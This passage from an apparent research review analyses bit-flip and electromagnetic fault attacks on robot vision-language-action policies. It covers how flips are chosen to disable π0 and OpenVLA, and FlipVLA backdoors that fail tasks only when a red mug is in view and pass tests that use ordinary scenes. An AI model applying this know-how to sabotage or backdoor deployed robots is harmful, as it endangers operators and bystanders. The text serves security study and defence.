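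A policy with undamaged weights could detect that the hand had drifted and steer it back. After the bit flips, the damaged weights that caused the drift also compute the correction. OpenVLA takes only the current image as input, so it cannot detect that its last ten movements all missed in the same direction.

This account fits the results, but final success rates cannot confirm it. Measuring the distance between the faulted arm and a clean one throughout an attempt would show whether the error grows gradually or the arm is already far off course after a few steps. This matters for safety because a monitor has more time to stop the arm if the error grows gradually.

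### Where the damaging bits lie

In OpenVLA, the highest-ranked flips are in an early layer of the language model, as are all three bits from the repeated ranking. Gao and colleagues call it layer 1 and describe it as the earliest, but they also refer to a layer 0, so it is probably the second. In OpenVLA-OFT, most of the selected flips are in either the same layer or the action head.

An error in an early layer can grow as it passes through all the later ones. Rakin and colleagues tested this idea on VGG16, an image classifier. Twenty flips in its first layer reduced accuracy on a ten-class test to 10%, the level of guessing, while 20 flips in its last layer left it at 85%. But they found the damaging bits spread more evenly in ResNets, which have connections that carry features past each layer. Language models have such connections too, so depth alone is probably not the explanation.

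The language model may be part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues found many of the critical bits in layer 1 of Llama 3.1, but in Gemma 3, Google's open model, the critical bits clustered in layers 11 to 17. Some language models produce a few internal features with extremely large values, and a weight connected to one of them can matter far more than its size suggests. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that a few individual weights are critical in some model families, but that removing the largest weights from other models has no effect. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that 100 flips aimed at large weights barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's actions.

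OpenVLA contains Llama 2, an older relative of Llama 3.1. OpenVLA's weak layer may therefore come from the language model and have persisted through robot training, rather than result from how OpenVLA decodes actions. Attacking a token policy built on a different language model would help to test this. If the damaging bits were in another layer, or the number of flips needed changed sharply, more of the weakness could be attributed to the language model.

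### Choosing the wrong movement

Most of these attacks aim only to make the robot fail, but an attacker can also use the same ranking to find flips that push the action towards a particular target. In one test on OpenVLA, three flips reversed the gripper command on 99% of steps, while the arm's movement deviated by only about 0.003. A robot with this fault would reach for an object almost normally but open its gripper when it should close it, and could drop whatever it was carrying. A monitor that checked only the arm's path would probably miss the fault.

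Flipping more bits disturbed the motion itself. With 30 flips, 60% of commands fell outside the range of the undamaged policy's commands, and 41% reversed direction. Gao and colleagues measured these effects on recorded images and did not test whether the gripper stays reversed when the robot acts on its own outputs. The gripper result is more worrying than a simple loss of function because it shows that a few flips can change one part of the action selectively, but it does not show that an attacker can control a complete task.

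### How much must the attacker know?

The flip budgets assume an unusually well-informed attacker. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) state the usual assumptions for this type of attack in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*: the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, knows where each weight is stored in memory, and can flip any bit precisely.

An attacker can realistically know the weights of a public model like OpenVLA, since anyone can download it and run the search on their own computer. But if a company fine-tunes OpenVLA on its own robots, the attacker will not have seen the new weights. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They searched for damaging bits in public language models, then flipped the bits at the same positions in vision-language models built on them,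 without a new search. The vision-language models answer questions about images but do not control robots.

For Llama 2, the team tested 64 bits from each search method, one at a time. Each of the 64 bits chosen by AttentionBreaker's method reduced the accuracy of three related Prismatic vision-language models by at least half, but only 2 of the 64 chosen by the method of Rakin and colleagues did so. OpenVLA is a Prismatic model further trained on robot data, so a search on public weights might well find bits that damage a private version. This has not been tested, and robot training could have changed which weights matter. In models built on Gemma 2, none of the bits from AttentionBreaker's method had this effect.

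Flipping any chosen bit is the harder assumption to meet, because a Rowhammer attacker can flip bits only where the memory has weak cells. *DeepHammer* (2020) accounted for this by skipping every bit that the memory could not flip in its search. It still broke 11 types of classifier with 2 to 24 flips, according to Karamat and colleagues, though other classifiers or memory chips might require more.

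## About 100 flips to stop π0: selected faults in flow-matching policies

An attacker can find three bit flips that stop OpenVLA using any of several measures of damage, but the choice of measure matters far more against π0, a flow-matching policy. Gao and colleagues compared two searches on π0 that differed only in the measure they maximised. One had no effect even with 1,000 flips, while the other stopped the policy with about 100.

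### A measure of damage with no slope

The obvious measure of damage is how far the faulted model's output lies from the clean model's. With a token decoder, an attacker can look for flips that make the clean model's chosen bin less probable. The clean model is never completely certain of that bin, so the bin's probability has a nonzero gradient that the search can use to rank bits. A flow-matching decoder outputs numbers without probabilities, so the natural counterpart is squared deviation, the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the faulted action and those in the clean one.

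Squared deviation cannot rank bits, as a model with a single weight w shows. Let the action be a = 2w and the clean weight 0.5, so the clean action is 1. The squared deviation is (2w − 1)², and its slope is 4(2w − 1), which is zero at w = 0.5. The search scores a flip by multiplying the slope by the change in the weight, so every flip scores zero, including one that raises the weight by 0.3 and moves the action from 1 to 1.6. Two other objectives do not have this problem:

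| Objective | Formula | Slope at w = 0.5 | Predicted gain from the flip | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation | (2w − 1)² | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Action size | (2w)² | 4 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| Fixed direction | 2w | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The same thing happens with billions of weights. A clean model's deviation from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and a smooth function is flat at its lowest point. The search therefore ranks flips mostly by rounding error, and its choices should be about as harmful as random ones. After 1,000 flips chosen this way, π0 succeeded in 76.7% of attempts, compared with 70% when undamaged.

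This problem comes from the objective, so it would affect a regression decoder too, but it has a known remedy. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a method for training classifiers that looks for the small input change that most alters the output. The gradient of that alteration is zero at the original input, for the same reason, so the method computes it a tiny random step away, where it is no longer zero. One such step was enough for good results on several benchmarks. Recalculating the gradient after each flip should help an attacker in a similar way, because the deviation is no longer zero after the first flip.

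The failure at 1,000 flips is therefore evidence against ranking the bits only once, at the clean weights. It provides little evidence about whether squared deviation is a good objective. Gao and colleagues kept the single ranking and changed the objective.

### Larger actions, or actions pushed one way

One alternative is to maximise the size of the action, measured as the sum of its squared values. This objective has a nonzero gradient wherever the action is not zero. The attack stopped π0 on LIBERO-Spatial, with no successes in 50 attempts, but it needed about 1,000 flips. In the random-flip control, the success rate was 76.0%.

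The other alternative is to push every action in one fixed direction. The attacker chooses a list of numbers u, one for each number in the action a, and maximises

J = u(1)·a(1) + u(2)·a(2) + …

If every entry of u is +1, J is the plain sum that the team also used against OpenVLA. This search needed about 100 flips, a tenth as many. Gao and colleagues call the objective "manifold escape", where the manifold is the narrow region in which a trained policy's actions normally lie.

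One plausible reason the fixed direction works so much better is that maximising size favours flips that exaggerate whatever movement the robot is already making, and that movement differs from frame to frame. Suppose one number in the action is +0.4 in one frame and −0.4 in another, and a flip adds 0.1 to both. The predicted gain in size is 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 in the first frame and −2 × 0.4 × 0.1 in the second. These cancel, so the size-maximising search gives the flip a score of zero, even though a constant push is the kind of error that carries an arm off course over a long task. The fixed-direction search gives the same flip a score of 0.2.

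Gao and colleagues examined a different kind of cancellation, between the ten denoising steps of a single chunk. They measured it with a coherence score, computed from the velocity errors c(1) to c(10) that the damaged weights cause at the ten steps:

coherence = |c(1) + … + c(10)| / (|c(1)| + … + |c(10)|)

The score is 1 if all ten errors point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. The team repeated both searches with ten random seeds, choosing 100 flips each time, and averaged the score over 51 combinations of recorded frame and starting noise. Flips chosen for a fixed direction scored 1.000 with every seed. Those chosen for size averaged 0.969, scoring lower with seven seeds and tying with three.

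This only weakly supports cancellation between steps as the explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.019 to 0.081, which includes zero. More importantly, a score of 0.969 means that the errors from the weaker search hardly cancel either, so it is hard to attribute a tenfold difference in flip budget to cancellation between steps. Gao and colleagues accept that they have not identified the cause. Cancellation between frames, as in the example above, would be compatible with their data, but the coherence score does not measure it.

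### Flip budgets for π0 and π0.5

Flow matching also complicates the search because the starting noise changes with every chunk. A flip that badly distorts one chunk may distort the next one less, even if the camera image is the same. In their most carefully matched test, Gao and colleagues averaged each bit's score over three recorded frames and two draws of noise.

They attacked π0 on two LIBERO suites and π0.5 on one. Physical Intelligence presented this newer model in *π0.5* (2025) as a policy for "open-world generalization". Each condition had 30 attempts:

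| Policy and suite | Clean | 30 selected flips | 100 selected flips | 300 selected flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Spatial | 21 | about half of clean | 0 (at about 100) | not listed | near clean with 300 |
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 26 | not listed | 1 | not listed | 21 with 100 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 28 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 29 with 300 |

On LIBERO-Object, successes fell from 26 to one after 100 selected flips, which clearly caused the damage. After 100 random flips, successes fell only to 21, and that drop could easily be chance, since a gap of that size would appear about one time in five even if random flips were harmless.

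These flip counts are approximate. The table has no entry for π0.5 between 100 and 300 flips, so the smallest number that stops the policy could be anywhere in that range. On LIBERO-Object, π0's success rate was still slightly above zero at 100 flips.

The π0.5 result is easier to interpret than the π0 result because the undamaged π0.5 policy worked well, succeeding in 28 of 30 attempts. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, which covers the open-source robotics library used for the π0 experiments, lists success rates on LIBERO-Spatial of 97.0% for its own version of π0.5 and 98.8% for the reference version. With only 30 attempts, 28 successes is consistent with either figure. The undamaged π0 failed 9 of its 30 attempts on the same suite, which makes it harder to compare how well the two models resist faults but hardly weakens the conclusion that about 100 selected flips ruin π0.

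Hugging Face recommends 10 attempts at each task, or 100 per suite, averaged over three random seeds, for a reproducible benchmark. A precise flip budget would require testing closer to that standard, repeated with several independent searches.

An attacker or tester who measured only open-loop deviation on recorded images would have judged π0 and OpenVLA about equally fragile. Three selected flips moved π0's actions by 0.363 per step, or 57% of their usual size, and three flips moved OpenVLA's by 62%. However, those three flips stopped OpenVLA completely, while π0 kept about half of its successes with 30 flips.

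Gao and colleagues also stored π0's weights in 4 bits instead of 8. With one scale per row, rounding alone cut the clean success rate to 10.0%, too low to test an attack. They attribute the loss to rounding errors that build up over the denoising steps. The policy worked again when each small group of weights had its own scale, and the attack again needed about 100 flips. OpenVLA still worked with one 4-bit scale per row. On this evidence, π0 is more sensitive than OpenVLA to small errors across all its weights, even though it withstands many more large errors in a few weights.

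Fewer than 100 flips can stop a flow-matching policy. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68 flips placed before the decoder stop another such policy, GR00T N1.7, when a trigger object is in view.

### Five directions

An attack that pushes all the numbers in an action upwards might succeed because of something peculiar to that direction, such as holding the gripper in one position. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on π0 with five choices of u: all +1, all −1, and three random directions. Even for the random directions, the search selected the flips, using a separate ranking for each direction. Each attack used 100 flips and the same 30 starting situations on LIBERO-Spatial.

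| Direction of the push | Successes in 30 attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 18 | 40.6% to 77.3% |
| All +1 | 2 | 0.8% to 22.1% |
| All −1 | 8 | 12.3% to 45.9% |
| Random direction 1 | 2 | 0.8% to 22.1% |
| Random direction 2 | 2 | 0.8% to 22.1% |
| Random direction 3 | 4 | 3.8% to 30.7% |

The policy succeeded in 8 of 90 attempts across the three random directions, so the attack does not depend on pushing everything upwards. After correction for five comparisons, the drops for +1 and all three random directions remain statistically significant, but the drop for −1 does not. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction affects the strength of the attack. That may be right, but a gap as large as the one between 8 successes and 2 would arise by chance about one time in twelve. OpenVLA showed a hint of the same pattern.

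With about 100 flips, the all-positive push left π0 with 2 successes in 30 in this test, compared with none in the earlier run. Two samples from the same success rate would often differ by that much, so the results are consistent. But only one of the π0 runs with that many flips ended with no successes, so the headline figure of "about 100 flips" is best read as the number that removes most of π0's successes.

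Even on that looser reading, sampling error cannot explain the gap between π0 and OpenVLA, although a better search might narrow it.

### Where the damaging bits lie

In π0, almost all the selected flips are in the action expert, which holds about 9% of the model's parameters. In the five-direction test, the search could choose from 414 linear layers, but every flip in all five rankings was in the expert. In four of the rankings, between 81 and 92 of the 100 flips were in the expert's last layer. The fifth, for one of the random directions, had 44 flips in the first layer and 43 in the last.

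The model's structure suggests why. Black and colleagues give the expert 18 layers, followed by a single linear projection that converts its features into velocities. An error in the last layer therefore passes through little more than this projection before it changes the velocity, at all ten steps. An error in the vision-language backbone takes a longer route, because the backbone's results reach the expert only through the attention layers, which supply information about the images and the instruction.

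OpenVLA's most damaging bits lie near the start of its language model, so a defender cannot assume that every policy has the same weak point. The weak point can also move within one policy. When Gao and colleagues reran the search with different seeds, the fixed-direction objective usually favoured the expert's last layer, while the action-size objective often favoured the thirteenth and sometimes the first. The evidence supports a concentration of damaging bits in the expert, but it is weaker on which layer matters most. Protecting 14% of the expert's weights did not stop the attack, because a new search found damaging bits elsewhere.

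### A real arm with altered weights

Gao and colleagues' only result on a physical robot comes from a test of π0.5 on a six-joint arm, whose task was to put a block in a bowl. A collaborator altered the policy in software rather than inducing faults in hardware. For each of 100 selected flips, the team calculated the value an INT8 weight would have after the flip and wrote it into the model.

| Condition | Successes in 20 attempts | 95% confidence interval |
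|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 45.7% to 88.1% |
| 100 selected changes | 0 | 0% to 16.8% |
| 100 random changes | 16 | 56.3% to 94.3% |

If the selected changes had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 14 successes and none would occur about once in 300,000 experiments of this size. The clean and random conditions do not differ measurably. On this real arm, the controller and real camera images did not compensate for the errors, a possibility the simulated attacks could not rule out.

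The random control is weaker than it appears. Of the 100 selected changes, 99 were in the output projection, the matrix that converts the expert's features into velocities, and one was in the expert's last layer. Ninety-six flipped the sign bit, and four flipped the next most significant bit. The random changes were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions. π0's output projection has only 1,024 weights for each number in an action, out of 3.3 billion in the whole model. If π0.5 is similar, 100 random changes would almost certainly all miss the output projection.

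Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their control does not match the selected changes by layer or bit position. A fairer control would flip the sign bits of 100 randomly chosen weights in the output projection. If those flips also stopped the arm, most of the damage would come from flipping sign bits anywhere in that matrix, and an attacker would hardly need to search for specific weights. If the arm kept working, the choice of individual weights would matter too.

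The output projection is a natural weak point. If a fault adds a constant error e to one of the velocities the projection computes, the finished action shifts by 10 × 0.1 × e = e over the ten steps, unless later steps correct it. The same matrix computes the velocities for every action in the chunk, so all the actions shift together. This is close to the constant push that the fixed-direction objective rewards.

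Curiously, the simulated attacks on π0 concentrated on the layer before the output projection. The search may not have included the projection itself, since the five-direction test covered 414 linear layers, whereas Gao and colleagues elsewhere count 422 in the whole model. If the output projection was among the missing eight, the layer before it was the nearest one the search could select. Either way, the real-arm study tested a different set of weights from the one that dominated the π0 simulations, so it confirms the simulation results only indirectly.

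The arm also failed more often than the simulated π0.5, which still succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts after 100 flips. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show that real robots are more vulnerable than simulated ones. The team calibrated the selected flips to the arm's specific task, while the attack in simulation had to work across a suite of tasks. The two policies were also trained differently, and the real one failed 6 of its 20 attempts even without flips.

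The study tested one set of bit flips on one arm and one task, so it does not show how often another search would succeed or whether the same flips would stop the robot from doing other tasks. It also did not test whether an attacker could physically flip 100 chosen bits in the memory of a robot's computer.

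## FlipVLA: flips that act only when a trigger object is in view

After the attacks described so far, a robot fails at nearly everything, so its operator would notice at the first test run. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Zhao and colleagues gave two robot policies such a backdoor by flipping 68 bits in each. The policies then succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts on every LIBERO suite when a red mug was in view, but worked about as well as before when it wasn't.

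*BadVLA* (2025) had already described VLA backdoors that an attacker creates through malicious training. Bit flips could add a backdoor to a deployed policy that someone else trained honestly.

### Earlier backdoors made from bit flips

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, made the first backdoor of this kind in an 8-bit image classifier. They flipped 84 bits out of the 88 million in its weights and designed a small pattern as the trigger. When they added the pattern to test images, the network put 92% of them in a class the attacker chose. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, later needed only one flip in networks with full-precision weights. Their attacks succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.06%.

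Planting such a backdoor in real memory is harder. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to do it with Rowhammer on actual hardware. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose, which can ruin the backdoor. Their method starts from a map of one chip's weak cells and accounts for every resulting flip. On three DDR4 chips, it misdirected close to 90% of triggered images and kept accuracy on ordinary images above 83%, though only in small classifiers with ten classes.

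When its trigger is absent, a backdoor in a robot policy has to stay inactive for a whole task, not just for one image at a time as in a classifier.

### A selector and an amplifier

Zhao and colleagues first measured how many channels, or individual internal features, are needed to tell whether a particular object, such as a mug, is in view. A few were enough in several layers of OpenVLA-OFT's projector and in the early layers of its language model. Because the network already has this information, the attacker only has to use the flips to connect it to something that disrupts the actions.

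The projector, which feeds image features to the language model, has three layers. Between layers, it applies an activation function called GELU to each channel. It uses the same weights for all 512 image patches from the two cameras. One channel in the second layer computes a weighted sum of a patch's 8,704 features, plus a constant. The first 60 flips, called the selector, change the weights and constant so that the result is strongly positive for some patches that show the mug and strongly negative elsewhere.

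GELU then removes the negative sums. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines the function as

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution is at most x. For a large positive x, this probability is almost 1 and the signal passes through unchanged. For a strongly negative x it is almost 0, so hardly anything passes.

The remaining eight flips, called the amplifier, all change the same weight in the third layer. This weight multiplies the channel's output. In the invented figures below, the flips raise it from 0.02 to 100.

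| Patch | Sum before GELU | After GELU | Times the original weight | Times the amplified weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the mug | 4 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Background, sum far below zero | −4 | −0.0001 | about 0 | −0.01 |
| Background, sum slightly below zero | −1 | −0.16 | −0.003 | −16 |

A background patch with a sum of −1 would still disturb the language model, so the selector has to push the background well below zero. Silencing the channel in ordinary scenes barely changes the model's actions. When Zhao and colleagues set each of the 4,096 channels at this point to zero in turn, the actions changed by about 0.001 or less on average, well below the 0.05 at which they consider that a task may be at risk.

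The amplifier is stronger because the weights are stored in BF16, where eight flips can rewrite a weight's entire exponent. INT8 limits how large a weight can become, so a single INT8 weight would be a much weaker amplifier, and an attacker might need several.

The second policy, GR00T N1.7, has a flow-matching decoder. According to its developer, NVIDIA (2026), the model has 3 billion parameters and consists of a vision-language model followed by a 32-layer transformer that denoises the actions. The attack flips bits in a similar group of layers connecting the two parts, so in both policies the disturbance starts before the action decoder.

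### Success with and without the mug

Zhao and colleagues take their main measure, the attack success rate, from *BadVLA*. If S is the original policy's task success rate and S′ the rate after the flips, then

attack success rate = (1 − S′(trigger) / S(trigger)) × S′(clean) / S(clean)

with a maximum of 100%. The first factor is the share of successes that the policy loses when the trigger is present. The second is the share that it keeps in clean scenes, which contain no added object. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, the calculation is (1 − 9.86/97.18) × 98.00/97.60, or 90.2%. A policy that always fails scores zero, because it keeps no successes in clean scenes. A high score means only that the robot fails when the trigger is present, not that the attacker can decide what it does instead.

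The team also tested scenes with distractors (added objects other than the trigger, such as mugs of other colours). The table shows task success (%) before and after the flips.

| Policy and suite | Red mug | Distractors only | Clean | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.2 → 9.9 | 97.9 → 92.7 | 97.6 → 98.0 | 90.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 90.0 → 1.0 | 90.0 → 89.2 | 96.2 → 96.0 | 98.7 |
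| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 96.6 → 0 | 97.8 → 97.4 | 99.5 → 98.5 | 99.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 75.5 → 2.0 | 77.0 → 71.0 | 95.0 → 94.5 | 96.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 95.0 → 7.5 | 97.0 → 96.3 | 96.5 → 97.0 | 92.6 |
| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 88.5 → 5.0 | 90.8 → 92.0 | 98.0 → 96.5 | 92.9 |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 97.0 → 0 | 98.5 → 97.8 | 98.5 → 99.0 | 100 |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 77.5 → 5.5 | 82.8 → 79.8 | 90.0 → 91.0 | 93.9 |

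Each row has its own set of flips. Zhao and colleagues fixed the budget at 68 for both policies in advance, so the equal numbers do not mean that the two decoders are equally resistant.

The samples are much larger than those in the attacks on OpenVLA and π0. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT made 4,320 attempts with the mug, 13,680 with distractors only and 500 in clean scenes. GR00T made 400, 400 and 200 respectively. The OpenVLA-OFT attempts are not fully independent, because the scenes with added objects start from only six initial states per task, but the collapse with the mug is still beyond doubt.

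The backdoor also causes some failures when the trigger is absent. In the distractor scenes of LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by about 5 points, or some 700 extra failures. On LIBERO-Long, however, most of the difference between clean and distractor scenes existed before the attack. The undamaged OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95% of clean attempts but in only about 76% with any added object. The attack success rate accounts for this by comparing the undamaged and attacked policies in the same kind of scene.

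### Which objects set off the fault

Most of the detailed tests used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. The success rate with the red mug stayed between 0% and 1.85% across several rotations, upright and upside down. It was at least 92% with green, blue, yellow and cyan mugs, 81% to 94% with purple mugs, and 65% to 83% with orange mugs, the closest in colour to red. The orange mugs probably activate the selector sometimes.

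Colour alone is not enough to trigger the attack. With red objects of other shapes in view, the policy still succeeded in 81% to 100% of attempts. The team also put a blue mug beside a red capsule or a red box, so that the scene contained the trigger's colour and shape in separate objects. The policy succeeded in about 95% of these attempts, compared with 2.8% when the red mug was present.

With the mug at half its usual size, the attack success rate was 81.0%. At one and a half times the usual size, it was 91.7%, only slightly higher than at normal size. Task success with the mug ranged from 0% to 9.7% across eight positions. The overall task success rate of 9.9% is higher than any of these results for a normal-sized mug, so the attack was presumably weaker in some scenes not covered by these breakdowns.

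Other objects can serve as triggers if the attacker prepares a separate set of flips for each. GR00T's success rate fell from 97.8% to 0.5% with a blue tetrahedron and from 96.8% to 0.3% with a green cube, over 400 attempts each. All these objects were computer-generated, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a physical robot. Real lighting, camera noise or a hand partly covering the mug might weaken the response.

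### From the mug to the movement

Either part of the backdoor alone barely affects task success. With the mug in view, GR00T succeeded in 380 of 400 attempts with no flips, 380 with only the selector flips, 379 with only the amplifier flips, and 30 with both.

The attack can make the robot fail with fewer than the full 68 flips. With the eight amplifier flips and 30 selector flips, OpenVLA-OFT's success with the mug was below 10%, while clean success was close to normal. Success with distractors was somewhat above 85%, and further selector flips mostly raised this figure, so they serve mainly to hide the backdoor.

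To trace the disturbance through OpenVLA-OFT, Zhao and colleagues ran the altered policy on 500 observations that contained the trigger. They replaced selected features, at one point in the network at a time, with the features the original policy computes from the same images. If the actions returned to normal, the disturbance must have passed through the replaced features.

The language model's first layer uses attention to combine information from image patches and words. Each patch has a key, which determines how strongly other parts of the input attend to it, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The error below is the average over the 56 numbers in an action chunk.

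| Features restored to their original values | Error in the actions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.218 |
| Keys of the image patches, first layer | 0.003 |
| Values of the image patches, first layer | 0.102 |
| Everything except the text, after the first layer | 0.217 |
| Only the text, after the first layer | 0.005 |

Restoring the keys removed nearly all the error, so the fault works mainly by changing what the rest of the input attends to. After the first layer, the damage that matters is in the text features. The mug therefore corrupts the model's representation of the instruction, and the later layers compute actions from this corrupted representation. This fits the finding that OpenVLA's most damaging bits lie near the start of its language model.

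### Why 68 random flips destroyed the policy

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with three others on LIBERO-Spatial, giving each 68 flips and 2,000 attempts. With the mug in view, a version of *BadVLA* that flips bits instead of retraining the model reduced success only from 99.0% to 91.9%. A search that chose all 68 bits together, without separating selector from amplifier, had almost no effect. The component test on GR00T suggests this is because the selector and amplifier each have little effect on the actions without the other, so a search that adds one flip at a time, based on immediate progress, has little to guide it.

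Random flips reduced success to zero in every kind of scene, even though 300 random flips hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT in Gao and colleagues' tests. The number format probably explains the difference. Gao and colleagues flipped bits in INT8 weights, whereas Zhao and colleagues used BF16, where flipping the top exponent bit can make a weight enormous. About four of 68 random flips would hit that bit, and the chance that none would is about 1%. Nearly all of these flips would change the bit from 0 to 1, and *RangeGuard* (2026), a study of memory protection for neural networks, finds that such exponent flips do far more harm than flips from 1 to 0.

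Vulnerability differs even among 16-bit formats. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds BF16 more vulnerable than FP16 in language models, because more of its bits belong to the exponent.

Zhao and colleagues describe the control only as random flips of weight bits, without saying whether the flips were spread across the whole model or confined to the projector. Either way, the control is a poor test of how special the chosen bits are, because a few exponent flips could account for the whole result. A better control would keep the same mix of bit positions but move the flips to other weights in the same layers.

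### A triggered attack that failed

Gao and colleagues also tried to build an attack triggered by a checkerboard pattern in the image. They adapted the goal of *T-BFA* (2020), in which 27 flips made a classifier label every hen as a goose while it kept 59% accuracy on the other classes. Without any flips, the pattern left the policy's success close to normal. The gradients with and without the pattern also pointed in clearly different directions, with a cosine of 0.24, where 1 would mean the same direction. These early results made it seem possible to find flips that mattered mainly when the pattern was present.

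The search penalised any change in clean behaviour. Across 30 flips, it kept a measure of the clean action tokens within three bins of the original while the triggered tokens moved away. But when the robot acted on its own outputs in clean scenes, its success fell to zero with 10 to 30 flips. Three bins are about 0.024 on a scale from −1 to +1, or a seventh of this policy's usual action size. An error of that size, always in the same direction, could plausibly ruin a 200-step task.

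FlipVLA deals with this problem through its structure, because GELU reduces the channel's output to almost nothing whenever the sum is far below zero. A penalty only discourages the search from choosing flips that cause errors in clean scenes. The two attacks also targeted different decoders. Zhao and colleagues could flip several bits in the same BF16 weight, while Gao and colleagues normally allowed one flip per INT8 weight. For the LIBERO-Spatial search, Zhao and colleagues also prepared 26,400 observations, with and without the mug.

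Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the failed attempt does not show that INT8 policies are safe from backdoors. The classifier that Rakin and colleagues attacked in 2019 had 8-bit weights too.

Delivering the flips through Rowhammer would be very hard because all eight amplifier flips must hit the same 16-bit weight. Even on the most vulnerable graphics card in the GPUThor tests, weak cells are too sparse for that unless several happen to lie together. An attacker who can write to memory through a corrupted page table, or tamper with the model file before the robot loads it, would not have this difficulty.

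### Tests that use only ordinary scenes

More attempts in ordinary scenes would not reveal this backdoor, because the policy works normally there. In 500 clean attempts on LIBERO-Spatial, the altered OpenVLA-OFT succeeded two more times than the original. An operator who approved the robot on that evidence would learn of the fault only when someone put a red mug on the table.

Adding varied objects to test scenes helps only if one of them is the trigger or closely resembles it. An orange mug might have made a tester suspicious of OpenVLA-OFT. But with the green cube as the trigger, GR00T succeeded in 96% of distractor attempts both before and after the flips, so a tester who never tried the cube would have seen nothing unusual. Comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy works without guessing the trigger, since any one of the 68 flips would reveal the tampering. The comparison has to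 continue after the robot enters service, because an attacker can flip the bits after the last test.

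## Electromagnetic pulses on a SmolVLA robot arm

In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to disturb the memory of a robot's computer while a real arm was working. They describe this as the first hardware fault attack on a VLA. Gao et al. and Zhao et al. changed their policies' weights in software instead.

A coil near the circuit board produces a brief, strong magnetic field. The changing field induces voltages in the circuits that carry data between the processor and its memory, so some bits arrive wrong. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, for example during maintenance, but doesn't need a password, a program on the machine or access to the model file.

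The computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, ran SmolVLA, a flow-matching VLA that Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) designed for cheap hardware. The model has 450 million parameters, about a seventh as many as π0. It controlled a low-cost arm with two cameras and six joints, including the gripper. The task was to pick up a red cube and place it in a transparent box.

SmolVLA computes each chunk of 50 actions in three stages. First, an image encoder turns each camera image into 64 feature vectors. A 16-layer language model then processes these vectors together with the instruction and the joint angles, and each layer stores its keys and values in a cache. Finally, the action expert generates the chunk in ten denoising steps, reading the cache during each one. The robot carries out about 0.6 seconds of the chunk before switching to the next.

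### Why one wrong bit becomes 16 random bytes

Jetson Orin boards encrypt everything in their main memory by default, according to the *Memory Encryption* page of NVIDIA's developer documentation. The memory controller encrypts data in 16-byte blocks before writing it and decrypts each block when reading it back. Every decrypted bit depends on every encrypted bit in the same block, so a single wrong encrypted bit makes about half of the 128 decrypted bits wrong, and the block is effectively random. Neighbouring blocks stay intact because the controller decrypts each one separately.

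Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020) had already described this effect in *MILR* for image classifiers on encrypted cloud machines. They point out that ordinary ECC suits the encrypted data, where errors are usually isolated, but can't repair the many wrong bits that an uncorrected error leaves after decryption.

The controller also cannot detect a damaged block. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38E*, which approves this encryption mode for storage devices, states that the mode protects confidentiality but does not authenticate the data. The controller therefore decrypts a damaged block as it would an intact one and passes on the result.

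Encryption prevents the precise bit flips that the attacks on OpenVLA and π0 depend on. An attacker who physically flips one encrypted bit, with a pulse or Rowhammer, changes a whole block and cannot choose the new values. However, encryption doesn't stop an attacker who already controls the computer, because it is transparent to software, and a program with access to the weights can still set each one exactly.

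In SmolVLA's FP16 format, a block holds eight weights. Trained weights are mostly small, but random bits often represent large numbers. Nearly half of all 16-bit patterns stand for finite numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more, and about four random blocks in five contain at least one number above 1,000 in magnitude. One pattern in 32 has all five exponent bits set to 1, which FP16 reserves for infinity and NaN. The chance that a random block contains at least one of these is therefore

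1 − (31/32)^8 ≈ 22%

The robot experiments used only FP16. The same disturbance would probably do less damage to an INT8 policy, because its weights cannot grow as large.

### How the team classified the faults

For each fault, Horvath and colleagues recomputed the chunk without the fault, using the same images, joint angles and starting noise. The noise has to match because a flow-matching policy produces a different plan for each draw of noise, even without a fault. They then measured the plan change Δ, the largest difference between the two chunks in any joint at any of the 50 steps. Δ is in degrees, except for the gripper, where it is a percentage of the gripper's range.

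- **Detected:** the chunk contains NaN, which the robot's software recognises.
- **Silent:** Δ is at least 10°, but the plan stays within the joint limits and no joint moves more than 10° between consecutive steps.
- **Erratic:** Δ is at least 10°, and the plan leaves the joint limits or contains a larger jump.
- **Small:** Δ is above zero but below 10°.
- **Unchanged:** the two chunks are identical.

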